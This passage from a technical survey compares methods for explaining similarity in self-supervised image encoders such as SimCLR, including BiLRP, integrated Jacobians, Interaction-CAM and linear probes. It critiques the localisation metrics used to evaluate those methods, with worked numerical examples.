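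To test whether this helps, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, a task in which the correct pairs are known. With γ = 0, the matrix contained spurious negative values, and γ = 0.09 removed much of this error. For VGG-16, an image classifier, they used values from 0.5 in the early layers down to 0 in the last ones. Photographs have no known correct pairs against which to check such choices, so anyone publishing a BiLRP matrix should also report the settings.

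The matrix entries are guaranteed to sum to the inner product for ReLU networks without constant terms. SimCLR's ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, which adds learned constants, so the sum can be somewhat off. Dividing every entry by the product of the two embedding lengths explains the cosine similarity instead, and leaves the entries' relative sizes unchanged.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applied BiLRP to SimCLR and to Barlow Twins, another method that trains on two altered views of each image. It found cases in which both relied on irrelevant features.

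### Integrated Jacobians

Researchers developed the next two methods for text or for models that compare images with text. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend integrated Jacobians, which some of them had introduced for text encoders. The method resembles BiLRP but replaces LRP with Integrated Gradients. For each embedding coordinate k, it averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the image:

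$$J_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt$$

With J′ as the same quantity for the second image, the value of a pair of pixels is

$$A_{ij}=(x_i-\bar x_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}J'_{kj}\Big)(x'_j-\bar x_j)$$

There is no γ to choose, and the method works for any differentiable encoder. But the baseline matters more than it does for a single image, because the entries sum to

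$$\big(f(x)-f(\bar x)\big)^\top\big(f(x')-f(\bar x)\big)$$

The matrix therefore explains the similarity between the two images' changes from the baseline. Multiplied out, this is the similarity of the pair, minus each image's similarity to the baseline, plus the baseline's similarity to itself. Moeller and colleagues treat the three baseline terms as close to zero, using a black image as the baseline for images and padding text as the baseline for text.

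This assumption cannot hold when both images use the same baseline and similarity is measured by cosine, because the baseline's cosine with itself is always 1. If two photographs have a cosine of 0.8 and each has a cosine of 0.6 with the black image, the entries sum to 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.6, not 0.8. A user should at least report the three baseline terms with the matrix. Opitz and colleagues describe an exact version whose entries sum to the similarity, but it requires fine-tuning the model, so it cannot explain an existing SimCLR encoder without changing it.

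Moeller and colleagues applied CLIP's image encoder to pairs of photographs, selecting a box in one and displaying the parts of the other that matched it. They showed only a few such examples, and all their measurements were on pairs of captions and images. The derivation therefore applies to SimCLR and SimSiam, but the measurements don't show how well the method works on them. To save computation, they also usually started from a late hidden layer instead of the pixels. In a transformer, each patch's representation at that depth already contains information from other patches, so a match between two patches may partly reflect their surroundings.

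### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Two regions of the same image can also matter as a pair, for example when they show similar birds and supply the same information. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians do not capture this because they only pair regions from different images.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, include both kinds of pair. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and the text and records the similarity each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, where M is the set of visible parts:

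$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Each part has its own value eᵢ, and each pair has an extra value e_{ij} that is added only when both parts are visible. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 with both birds hidden, 0.80 with either one visible and 0.85 with both. Each bird then has a value of 0.50, and the pair has a value of −0.45 because one bird raises the similarity almost as much as two.

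Each part stays visible with probability p. A higher p hides less, so the masked inputs look more like ordinary ones. Baniecki and colleagues also save computation by encoding the masked images and texts separately, then comparing every image with every text. This works equally well for two images. With 200 masked versions of each, 400 passes through the encoder give 40,000 similarities.

The larger obstacle is the number of pairs. An image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens have 5,880 pairs between them, while two such images have 38,416, plus another 38,220 within the images. Dividing each image into a 7 by 7 grid would reduce the total to 4,753 but lose detail. In Moeller and colleagues' tests, InteractionLIME, an earlier method that also fits a formula to masked inputs, worked well for captions but poorly for images, perhaps because a caption has about 10 tokens and an image about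 200 patches. With two images, both inputs would have this problem.

### Averaged Transforms

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) introduces three methods designed specifically for image encoders that train on two views. The paper applies them to SimSiam, Barlow Twins, two sizes of SimCLRv2 (a later version of SimCLR) and MoCo v3, which trains a vision transformer alongside a slowly updated copy. All three produce a heat map for each image instead of a matrix of pairs.

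Averaged Transforms examines how an alteration such as blur or colour change affects the similarity. The map can vary with the strength of the blur, so the method applies a range of strengths to the second image. At each strength, it computes the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to both images. It then averages the gradients and multiplies them by the pixel values.

The cosine is almost flat near its maximum, so if the second image is a copy of the first, the weakest alterations contribute little to this average and the map mostly reflects the stronger ones.

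Sammani and colleagues blend the first image step by step into the fully altered second one. This works well for removing colour, because every blend is a partly faded photograph. It works less well for rotation, because blending an upright picture with a rotated one gives a double exposure rather than a picture rotated halfway.

### The context problem and Pairwise Occlusion

The simplest test for a pair is to slide a dark square across one image, leave the other unchanged and record how far the similarity drops. Sammani and colleagues call this Conditional Occlusion and point out that it can miss important features. If the square covers a heron's head, the body and reeds are still visible in both photographs and may keep the similarity high. The head then appears unimportant even if the encoder uses it whenever it is visible.

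Pairwise Occlusion hides a random rectangle in each image at the same time. When both rectangles cover the head, the encoder can no longer match either head with anything. The method tries 100 pairs of rectangles, each covering 10% to 30% of its image, and converts the resulting similarities into importance values with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. (Taken literally, the description would give the highest weight to the rectangles that mattered least, so the code presumably reverses the sign.)

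A drop in similarity may come from only one of the two rectangles, for instance if one covers a dog's face and the other covers plain background. The method therefore gives all the credit to the image whose embedding has the smaller norm after masking, on the assumption that its rectangle hid strongly activated features. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the norm, so this rule can credit the wrong image.

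The method was motivated by cases where matching points in both images are hidden at once, but it rarely tests them. If the rectangles cover 20% of each image on average, a given point and its counterpart are both hidden in only about 4 of the 100 trials. The rectangles can also make the images more alike, since both contain a dark shape. Pairwise Occlusion only partly corrects a real flaw in the simpler test, and Sammani and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler test scored better on nearly all their measures.

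### Interaction-CAM and the activation grid

Interaction-CAM adapts Grad-CAM to two images by giving more weight to channels that are active in both. For each channel k, it averages the activations over each image and multiplies the two averages to get jᵏ. (Sammani and colleagues also tried the maximum and an attention-based average.) It multiplies jᵏ by a gradient term gᵏ and computes a map for each image:

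$$E(p)=\sum_k\big[j^k g^k\big]_+A_k(p)$$

The gradient term multiplies the similarity's gradients for channels in the two images and keeps the largest product for each channel. A channel that would lower the similarity has a negative gradient, but the product of two negative gradients is positive, so the channel can still brighten the map. The term also adds no information about location at the last layer of a ResNet, because the encoder averages over the grid there, which gives all positions in a channel the same gradient.

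For the embedding h of a ResNet, a simpler calculation gives the exact contribution of every pair of grid positions. Since h is the average of the activations at P positions,

$$\langle h,h'\rangle=\frac1{P^2}\sum_{p,q}\langle A(p),A'(q)\rangle$$

where A(p) is the vector of all channels at position p. Take the earlier photograph with activations (8, 0) at the bird and (4, 6) at the reeds, and compare it with one that has (6, 2) at its bird and (0, 8) at its reeds. The embeddings are (6, 3) and (3, 5), with an inner product of 33:

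| | Bird in second photograph | Reeds in second photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in first photograph | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Reeds in first photograph | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The bird in the first photograph contributes 36% of the similarity. Interaction-CAM without the gradient term assigns the bird 47% of the map because this version multiplies by the first image's activations twice.

This grid matrix takes only two forward passes, but it is as coarse as LaFAM's maps. It also has no negative entries, because the activations come from a ReLU, so it can't show when a pair of regions lowers the images' similarity. In CLIP, by contrast, Moeller and colleagues found negative values for 65.6% of the comparisons between an object in a caption and a different object in the image.

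Moeller and colleagues also describe Interaction-CAM as a special case of integrated Jacobians with one step and a zero baseline. The formulas don't quite match, because the one-step version gives a matrix of pairs and does not take a maximum over channels. If they tested the one-step version, their results do not directly apply to the original Interaction-CAM.

### Which layer to explain

The activation grid explains the averaged features h, but SimCLR's training loss compares the projected vectors z. Sammani and colleagues therefore object to methods that stop at h. They argue that models such as SimCLR learn similarity through invariance, meaning they give the same output despite changes such as blur, and that the projection head encodes this invariance. If so, an explanation of h omits an essential part of what the model learned.

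One reason to explain similarity at the representation h is that people reuse it. Kauffmann and colleagues explain similarity there, in what they call representation space, because classifiers later built on h can inherit any of its flaws.

Sammani and colleagues are right that the head matters. In the rotation experiment described earlier, z retained almost no information about the angle. A heron photograph and its rotated copy may therefore be more similar in z than in h, and a map for h could show differences that no longer affect z. But the layers before the head also create some invariance. In their appendix, Sammani and colleagues reconstructed images from successive layers of a contrastively trained ResNet-50, before the projection head, and the colours faded as the layers got deeper.

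A test by Eberle and colleagues suggests that the most invariant layer of a network is not necessarily the most useful one for a new task. In VGG-16, similarity at the last feature layer depended mainly on the eyes or nose of a face, while an earlier layer matched more of the face. The last layer was more stable across neighbouring video frames, but a linear classifier identified 605 people with 19% accuracy from it, compared with 62% from the earlier layer. This is only an analogy for contrastive encoders, because VGG-16 learned from labels and these layers are not a projection head.

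The choice between h and z should depend on which comparison the user wants to understand. The method has to start from h to explain search results ranked by h, and from z to explain why SimCLR's training treats two views as the same. A method that includes the projection head may correctly show that colour is irrelevant to z, but this could mislead someone whose search engine uses the colour information in h.

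### Is the extra information worth the cost?

BiLRP takes less computation to explain z than h, because it needs one backward pass per coordinate for each image, and z has 128 coordinates while h has 2,048. Integrated Jacobians repeats these passes at every step along the path. Sammani and colleagues measured the times below on a single graphics card.

| Method | Result | Work for one pair |
|---|---|---|
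| Activation grid, h | 49 × 49 matrix | 2 forward passes |
| Interaction-CAM | Two heat maps | 0.05 seconds |
| Pairwise Occlusion | Two heat maps | 0.26 seconds |
| Averaged Transforms | Two heat maps | 0.41 seconds |
| BiLRP, z | Matrix of pairs | 256 backward passes |
| BiLRP, h | Matrix of pairs | 4,096 backward passes |
| Integrated Jacobians, h, 50 steps | Matrix of pairs | 204,800 backward passes |

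Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation by randomly projecting the features onto 100 dimensions, which needs only 200 backward passes. The projection also changes the similarity slightly. With a standard Gaussian projection, a cosine of 0.8 would typically be off by about 0.13, so comparing the matrix's total with the original similarity is a useful check.

Examining only one region can avoid most of the computation. The program can calculate how that region changes the first image's embedding, then find which pixels in the second image contribute to the similarity with that change. With integrated Jacobians and 50 steps, this takes about 50 passes for each image.

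The matrix is also hard to read, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues used smaller images and combined the pixels into patches, which still left 65,536 pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues draw lines between matching patches and omit the weakest matches. Moeller and colleagues select one region and show its matches as a heat map, which is probably easier to read and closer to the user's question.

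Two separate maps, one per image, are often enough, and each can take as little as one backward pass. If all pair values are positive and the heron accounts for 90% of the similarity in both maps, the match between the two herons must account for at least 80%. If the heron and the reeds each account for half in both maps, we can't tell from the maps whether the heron in one image matches the heron or the reeds in the other, so the full matrix of pair values is worth computing.

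Even a complete matrix shows only where the matches are, so a strong link between two herons could reflect their shape, colour or texture. Sammani and colleagues examined 50 pairs of images that showed different objects with a similar texture. They had to infer from the highlighted areas whether the maps explained the similarity by texture, and judged that they did in 64% of the pairs.

In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) explain the similarity of two images by dividing it among concepts instead of pixels. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. Then they remove one direction at a time from each embedding and record how far the similarity falls. Example crops show the user what each direction seems to represent. The method needs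 no labels, and on their test images, removing directions produced embeddings closer to ordinary ones than masking pixels did.

Roberts and colleagues also show that a linear formula can recover the similarity from the concept values with high accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, for an inner product, the values for each image add up to roughly the whole similarity by construction. The result mainly confirms that the learned directions reproduce the embeddings well. The user still has to decide from the crops whether a direction means "heron", "long neck" or "grey feathers".

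## Adding labels afterwards with a linear classifier

With a linear probe, the user names a class and training then finds a direction for it in embedding space, so the user does not have to guess what the direction means. A stronger argument for probes is that many people who use an encoder train a classifier on its embeddings, which gives them class scores. Explaining those scores with ordinary methods avoids the search for a substitute target and explains the predictions that people act on.

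### How the probe chooses a direction

For class c, the probe computes

$$s_c(x)=w_c^\top f(x)+b_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,f_k(x)+b_c$$

With a linear attribution method, the map for this score is the sum of the coordinate maps weighted by w_{ck}. Label-free methods combine the same coordinate maps using weights that don't come from a classifier. The inner product uses the image's own embedding, LaFAM weights every coordinate equally, and COCOA uses a direction derived from example images.

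The earlier photograph has activations (8, 0) at the bird and (4, 6) at the reeds, and its embedding is (6, 3). A species probe with weights (1, 0) for "heron" gives a score of 6, with 4 from the bird and 2 from the reeds. A habitat probe with weights (0, 1) for "marsh" gives a score of 3, all from the reeds.

### One encoder, two ways to train the probe

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) tested how much such maps depend on the probe's training. They froze ResNet-50 encoders trained with MoCo v2, which, like SimCLR, uses negatives, and with BYOL and DINO, which, like SimSiam, don't. For comparison, they added CLIP and an encoder trained with labels.

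Each probe was trained on ImageNet with one of two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and rewards a high probability for the correct class. Binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no decision.

Their main measure was a grid test. The program arranges nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid, explains the score for one class, and calculates how much of the positive attribution falls on the matching image. Spreading the attribution evenly would score 11%. With LRP, the results were:

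| Encoder | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary | Grid score, cross-entropy | Grid score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| Trained with labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

Switching to the binary loss hardly affected accuracy but raised the grid scores by 18 to 40 points. CLIP's score rose from 19% to 51%. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of altered copies of an image, also improved.

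On these ordinary ResNets, Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values did not improve consistently. Grad-CAM's maps became more spread out for MoCo v2 and BYOL and more concentrated for DINO. When Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, the binary loss had a consistent advantage only with LRP. For self-supervised vision transformers, three methods designed for that architecture gained 3 to 12 points on the grid test.

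With the binary loss, the LRP scores range from 32% to 92% across encoders, a wider gap than changing the loss produced for any one encoder. This doesn't quite fit Gairola and colleagues' conclusion that the probe's training matters much more than how the encoder was trained. No encoder scored best with every explanation method, but that doesn't mean the choice of encoder had little effect.

They also replaced the linear probe with networks of two or three layers. The best results came from B-cos layers, which respond more strongly to inputs that line up with their weights. With Integrated Gradients on the ordinary encoders, replacing the linear probe with three B-cos layers raised the grid score from 69% to 83% for MoCo v2, from 83% to 85% for BYOL and from 70% to 89% for DINO. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.4 points. Conventional layers also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score.

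A deeper probe is useful for building a classifier, but less useful for studying the encoder. A linear probe can only reweight the embedding's coordinates, whereas a deeper one can learn new combinations of them, so a clearer map may be due to what the added layers learned.

### Why the map changes when the encoder does not

Gairola and colleagues suspect that a property of the softmax is the cause. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class adds vᵀf(x) to every score. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so neither they nor the cross-entropy loss change. But the map for each class now includes the map for vᵀf(x).

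Suppose the species probe has weights (1, 0) for "heron" and (0.5, 0) for "gull". The scores for the photograph are 6 and 3, which gives "heron" a probability of 95%. Adding v = (−1, 1) to both weight vectors changes the scores to 3 and 0, but the probability stays at 95%.

| Score explained | Bird | Reeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, original weights | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Heron, shifted weights | 0 | 3 | 3 |
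| Heron minus gull, either version | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The shifted heron map is identical to the map for "marsh", although the classifier's predictions haven't changed. Gairola and colleagues built a pair of equivalent probes like this for a real encoder, and the probes' LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test.

Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because raising every score also raises the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes, which increases the loss. Explaining the difference between two class scores also works, as the last row shows, and needs no retraining. With many classes, one can subtract the average weight vector from each class's weights.

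It is less certain that this freedom explains the measured gap. Under plain gradient descent, the cross-entropy updates for all the classes sum to zero, so training would never move the average weight vector. Gairola and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that can move the average because it rescales each weight's update separately. Subtracting the average from their trained probes and repeating the grid test would show how much of the gap it explains.

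They also argue that a linear probe's maps must reflect the encoder, since the probe only combines existing features. This is true of the regions a map highlights. If a species score depends on the beak, the embedding must record something about the beak. But a region can be missing from the map because of the probe's weights alone, as the bird is in the second row of the table. Anyone comparing two encoders through probes should therefore train both probes the same way and explain the same kind of score.

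### Does contrastive training already find the classes?

If contrastive training sorted images by class without being given the classes, it might be possible to read class directions from the encoder with no probe at all. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, seem to offer grounds for this. In SimCLR, two different heron photographs count as negatives for each other. The supervised loss in their comparison leaves out such same-class negatives and is otherwise identical. For C classes of equal size, they prove that

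$$0\le \mathcal L_{\text{unlabelled}}-\mathcal L_{\text{supervised}}\le\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big)$$

With 100 classes, only about 1% of the negatives share the image's class, so removing them hardly changes the loss. The factor e² covers the worst case, in which those negatives have a cosine of 1 and all the others have a cosine of −1. Removing them changes the loss by at most 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100.

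The proof holds for any network, images and alterations, but it uses a variant of SimCLR's loss that leaves the positive pair out of the denominator, and it sets the temperature τ to 1. For other temperatures, the same argument gives e^{2/τ} in place of e². At τ = 0.1, the limit for 100 classes is about 15, which is too large to be informative.

Even the tight version of the theorem doesn't show which classes the encoder has learned. Luthra and colleagues point out that it holds for every way of dividing the images into groups of the same size. That includes random groups, so the theorem cannot justify interpreting a direction as "heron". The loss is also "supervised" only in a weak sense, because it stops pushing herons apart but does not directly pull them together.

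Similar losses do not guarantee similar embeddings. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained encoders from the same starting weights, with the same batches and image alterations. They compared the encoders using a score that equals 1 when two encoders produce the same pattern of similarities among images. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the unlabelled encoder scored 0.87 against the one trained without same-class negatives, but only 0.043 against one trained with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Agreement declined when training continued much longer, and the theoretical guarantees can become too loose to be informative after the first few passes of large-scale training.

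The first paper's experiments are better evidence about classes than its theorem. Contrastive training only modestly reduced the overall spread within classes, relative to the distance between their centres, but the spread along the line joining two class centres fell by about a factor of ten. Linear probes trained on 100 labelled images per class reached 72.9% on mini-ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for the encoder trained without same-class negatives. Such embeddings therefore contain directions that separate classes, but finding the class centres requires labelled images.

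*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) derives the best least-squares probe for two equally common classes and whitened embeddings, which have an average of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. The probe's weights equal half the difference between the two class averages.

Ordinary embeddings are not whitened, so the probe also corrects for variation within the classes, which can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose heron pictures average 1 unit more than other pictures on a bird coordinate and 0.5 more on a reed coordinate. Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best weights are then in the ratio 2 to −1. The probe subtracts the reed coordinate to cancel variation that the two coordinates share, so the map would show reeds as evidence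 against a heron even though heron pictures contain more reeds.

For some tasks, the encoder may keep little of the information a probe needs. Luthra and colleagues measured how well several self-supervised encoders preserved 40 attributes of faces. Some attributes were almost fully recoverable, but the average was clearly lower. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) describes an earlier and more extreme case, in which contrastive encoders learned the object in the background and ignored the digit in front of it. A digit probe on such an encoder would have low accuracy, which is a sign that its maps are not trustworthy.

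### Contrastive encoders trained with labels

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* applies Grad-CAM through a linear probe to encoders whose contrastive training used labels. It compares cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss, and the triplet loss, which uses one positive and one negative for each image. Models trained with these losses reached accuracies of 89.2%, 85.9% and 82.6%, respectively, on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

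The supervised contrastive encoder had the best maps on several measures. When the program deleted the most important pixels first, the class output fell fastest for this encoder, with an area under the curve of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for cross-entropy. Its maps also changed less when the program added slight noise to the image, but they were less specific to the class. The similarity between the maps for the predicted class and a random other class was 0.34, compared with 0.20 for cross-entropy.

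The paper cautions that the deletion result may not mean the cross-entropy maps are less faithful, because contrastive encoders may give more reliable outputs for damaged images. The training also differed in more than the loss, since only the contrastive encoders were trained on images with colour changes and blur.

The paper describes its comparison with object outlines as too noisy to interpret, which may be overcautious. The map's highest point lay on the object in 84% of images for cross-entropy, 85% for the supervised contrastive loss and 67% for the triplet loss. The reported spread of 0.37 around the 84% figure describes variation between images, because individual hits and misses at that rate produce a spread of that size. The average over even 500 images would have an error of only about 0.02, so the triplet encoder probably does perform worse.

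Little of this carries over to SimCLR. The method works for any encoder with a probe, but the score of 0.043 on Tiny-ImageNet suggests that supervised contrastive training arranges images very differently.

### Labelled concepts inside unlabelled encoders

A single weight vector per class also assumes that the encoder represents the class similarly in every picture. Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026) checked this on street scenes in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*. For each picture and each concept, such as "car", they fitted a vector of channel weights that reproduces the concept's outline from the encoder's activations. They then tested whether the vectors for each concept cluster across pictures.

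Paulke and colleagues compared four encoders on a measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1. Barlow Twins scored 0.54, a denoising autoencoder 0.73, an encoder trained to predict where a patch came from 0.53, and an untrained network 0.43. For Barlow Twins, the vectors for "car" and "person" overlapped, which they attribute partly to the two appearing together. Its training may also contribute, since one crop of a street photograph can show a car and another a pedestrian, and the loss is lower when the two crops have similar embeddings.

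The untrained network's score shows that much of the apparent structure arises without any learning, perhaps because the method fits every vector to a human-drawn outline. Paulke and colleagues also report that encoders with better-separated concepts were better at segmentation. The three trained encoders ranked in the same order on both measures, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

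### What the probe leaves out

The main objection to probes is that their maps leave out features that aren't needed for the task. A probe with ten classes has ten weight vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so at least 2,038 independent directions have no effect on its scores. Those directions could encode the reeds, the lighting or a photographer's watermark, and a map for "heron" would show none of them. The watermark could still affect an image search that uses the same embeddings.

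A map that leaves out features with no effect on a probe's scores suits cases where that probe is the classifier in use, since those features cannot affect its decisions and would only clutter the map. Users can train another probe if another task matters, but this approach is less suitable for an encoder whose later uses are still unknown. Training a probe to detect watermarks, for example, requires someone to have noticed and labelled them, so a search for unexpected features has to begin with a label-free map.

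## Do maps that cover the object show what the encoder uses?

Label-free methods often give different maps for the same photograph and encoder, so a user needs a way to choose between them. Most studies compare the maps with annotations, the boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects. A localisation score measures how much a map overlaps the annotated object. This score depends only on the map and the annotation, so a high score does not by itself show that the encoder used the object.

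### Three ways to measure overlap

The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Relevance rank is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where k is the number of pixels the object covers. Relevance mass is the sum of the positive values on the object divided by the sum of all positive values in the map.

In this map of nine pixels, the heron covers the three in bold and the rest are reeds:

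| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **6** | 8 | 4 |
| Middle | **5** | **3** | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The highest value, 8, lies on the reeds, so the map misses in the pointing game. Two of the three highest values lie on the heron, and the heron's values add up to 14 out of 30. A rectangular box around the heron would also include the 8, which changes all three results:

| Measure | Outline, 3 pixels | Box, 4 pixels |
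|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Relevance rank | 67% | 75% |
| Relevance mass | 47% | 73% |
| Average score of a random map | 33% | 44% |

The scores rise even though the map and the encoder stay the same. A random map's average score on every measure equals the share of the image that the annotation covers, so it rises too.

### The comparisons on SimCLR

Three studies used the same published SimCLR weights and the same evaluation software, Quantus. All the scores below are percentages.

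| Study and images | Method | Pointing game | Relevance rank | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickstrøm and colleagues, VOC | RELAX | 68.7 | 54.2 | – |
| | Averaged gradients | 59.9 | 41.2 | – |
| Karjauv and Albayrak, ImageNet-S | LaFAM | 92.1 | 61.4 | 53.3 |
| | RELAX | 88.3 | 58.1 | 46.2 |
| Møller and colleagues, VOC | NEM-U | – | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| | RELAX | – | 70.9 | 61.2 |
| | Label-free Integrated Gradients | – | 53.0 | 53.6 |

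Wickstrøm and colleagues used 1,000 images from VOC's 2007 test set and ran RELAX three times. With that many images, the choice of images adds an error of about 1.5 points to the pointing score, so RELAX's lead of 8.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. RELAX also led on COCO, 85.2% to 75.9%.

ImageNet-S is a version of ImageNet with object outlines. Karjauv and Albayrak used 11,294 of its images, leaving out any with annotated objects of more than one class. LaFAM also had the higher pointing score on 753 images from VOC 2012, 94.7% against 91.6%. Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge that using more masks with smaller cells could improve RELAX's maps but would take more computation.

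Møller and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 VOC images with bounding boxes. Label-free Integrated Gradients, which explains the inner product, scored well below RELAX on both relevance mass and relevance rank. On COCO, NEM-U again had a higher relevance mass than RELAX (65.6% against 56.1%), but a lower relevance rank (56.2% against 66.5%).

### Why the winner depends on the measure

In Møller and colleagues' test on VOC, setting uncertain pixels to zero, as U-RELAX does, raised the relevance mass from 61.2% to 66.1% but lowered the relevance rank from 70.9% to 61.9%. Removing low values outside the object increases the share of total relevance that lies on the object. But the zeroed pixels are all tied, and computing relevance rank still requires ordering them if the object is large.

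The same effect can penalise a correct map. For example, an animal might cover 40% of a photograph while the encoder uses only its head, which covers 10%. A faithful map puts all its weight on the head, so its relevance mass is 100%. But relevance rank is computed over the 40% of pixels ranked highest. If the pixels outside the head are in random order, a third of the remaining places go to the animal's body, and the relevance rank is 50%.

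NEM-U learns to select a set of pixels. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that relevance mass favours methods that do this, while relevance rank favours methods that order every pixel. NEM-U's relevance mass also depends on the two constants in its training loss. Across nine combinations of these constants for SimCLR on VOC, it ranged from 53.4% to 76.2%, and four of the nine results were below RELAX's 61.2%. Whether NEM-U scores higher than RELAX therefore depends on the constants, although Møller and colleagues call the method robust to them.

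Measures also disagree about other explanation methods. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, found that one method more often placed its highest value inside the annotated boxes, while another placed a larger share of its positive values there.

### Why RELAX scores 54.2% in one study and 70.9% in another

Both figures are relevance ranks for RELAX applied to SimCLR on VOC. The difference probably comes from the VOC images or their annotations rather than from different RELAX settings, because the two studies roughly agree on COCO. Wickstrøm and colleagues report 69.8% there, and Møller and colleagues report 66.5%. The encoder trained with labels shows the same pattern, with 56.4% and 71.9% on VOC but 70.2% and 68.9% on COCO.

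Møller and colleagues merged the bounding boxes of all the objects in an image into one region. Wickstrøm and colleagues also merged the annotations, but they mention both boxes and outlines and don't say which they used for VOC. Outlines would explain the lower score because they cover less of the image. Karjauv and Albayrak used outlines on VOC 2012, and their relevance rank for RELAX was 54.55%, almost the same as the 54.2%.

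This explanation has a problem, because Wickstrøm and colleagues describe a sample of 1,000 images and the VOC 2007 test set has outlines for only 210. Outlines are still the most likely cause, but only if some of the images came from another part of VOC.

The pointing scores for RELAX on VOC differ even more, at 68.7% and 91.6%, and outlines cannot explain this gap. Karjauv and Albayrak selected images with a single class, which may be easier. They also enlarged their maps without smoothing, so each cell of a 7 by 7 map becomes a block of 1,024 pixels with the same value. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that when a whole region ties for the highest value, it counts as a hit if even one of its pixels falls on the object. This helps LaFAM and RELAX alike in Karjauv and Albayrak's study, but it makes the study's pointing scores hard to compare with those from smoother maps.

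### How well a map can score without the encoder

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured chance levels on 1,000 images from ImageNet-S. A random pixel fell inside the object's box about 60% of the time, while the object's outline covered only 18% of the image on average. On three classifiers, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score with boxes, but only 51% to 60% of its relevance mass fell inside the outlines. With outlines, a method based on the variance of gradients matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks tested.

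These networks learned from labels, but the chance levels depend only on the images and annotations. These levels therefore also help to interpret LaFAM's relevance mass of 53.3%, although it was measured on a different set of ImageNet-S images. That figure is probably far above chance, but almost half of the map's weight lies outside the object.

Møller and colleagues give no chance level for their merged boxes, but their COCO results suggest it is about 44%. For some values of the constants, NEM-U's relevance mass on COCO was 43.9% or 44.1% for two quite different encoders, probably because the masks had become almost uniform. A uniform mask's relevance mass equals the share of the image that the boxes cover. If this estimate is right, label-free Integrated Gradients barely exceeded chance for SimCLR on COCO, with a relevance rank of 47.9%.

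Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues tested a blurred spot at the centre of every image, which depends on neither the image nor the network. It scored close to the maximum in the pointing game and beat every real method on two other overlap measures. They also found that a faulty version of relevance propagation, whose values summed to zero instead of the class score, still scored 93% in the pointing game on one network.

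Guessing that the object is at the centre of the image works less well on harder images. In a benchmark from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), this guess scored 27.8% in the pointing game, against 37.7% for plain gradients. The three SimCLR studies do not report a score for this guess, so it is unclear how much of their methods' success comes from objects usually being near the centre.

### Should a good map cover the object?

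Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that an explanation should emphasise the regions that contain the objects. Møller and colleagues use overlap as a stand-in for how closely a map agrees with a person's account of what matters in the picture. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) also draws a conclusion about the encoders, that captions lead to more "semantically grounded explanations", because its maps put less weight on the background for encoders tuned on captions than for those tuned on classification.

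There is a reasonable argument for judging maps by whether they overlap objects. Linear probes can recover object classes from SimCLR's embeddings, so the embeddings must contain information correlated with the objects. If a method's maps rarely overlap objects across thousands of ordinary photographs, the maps may plausibly be noise.

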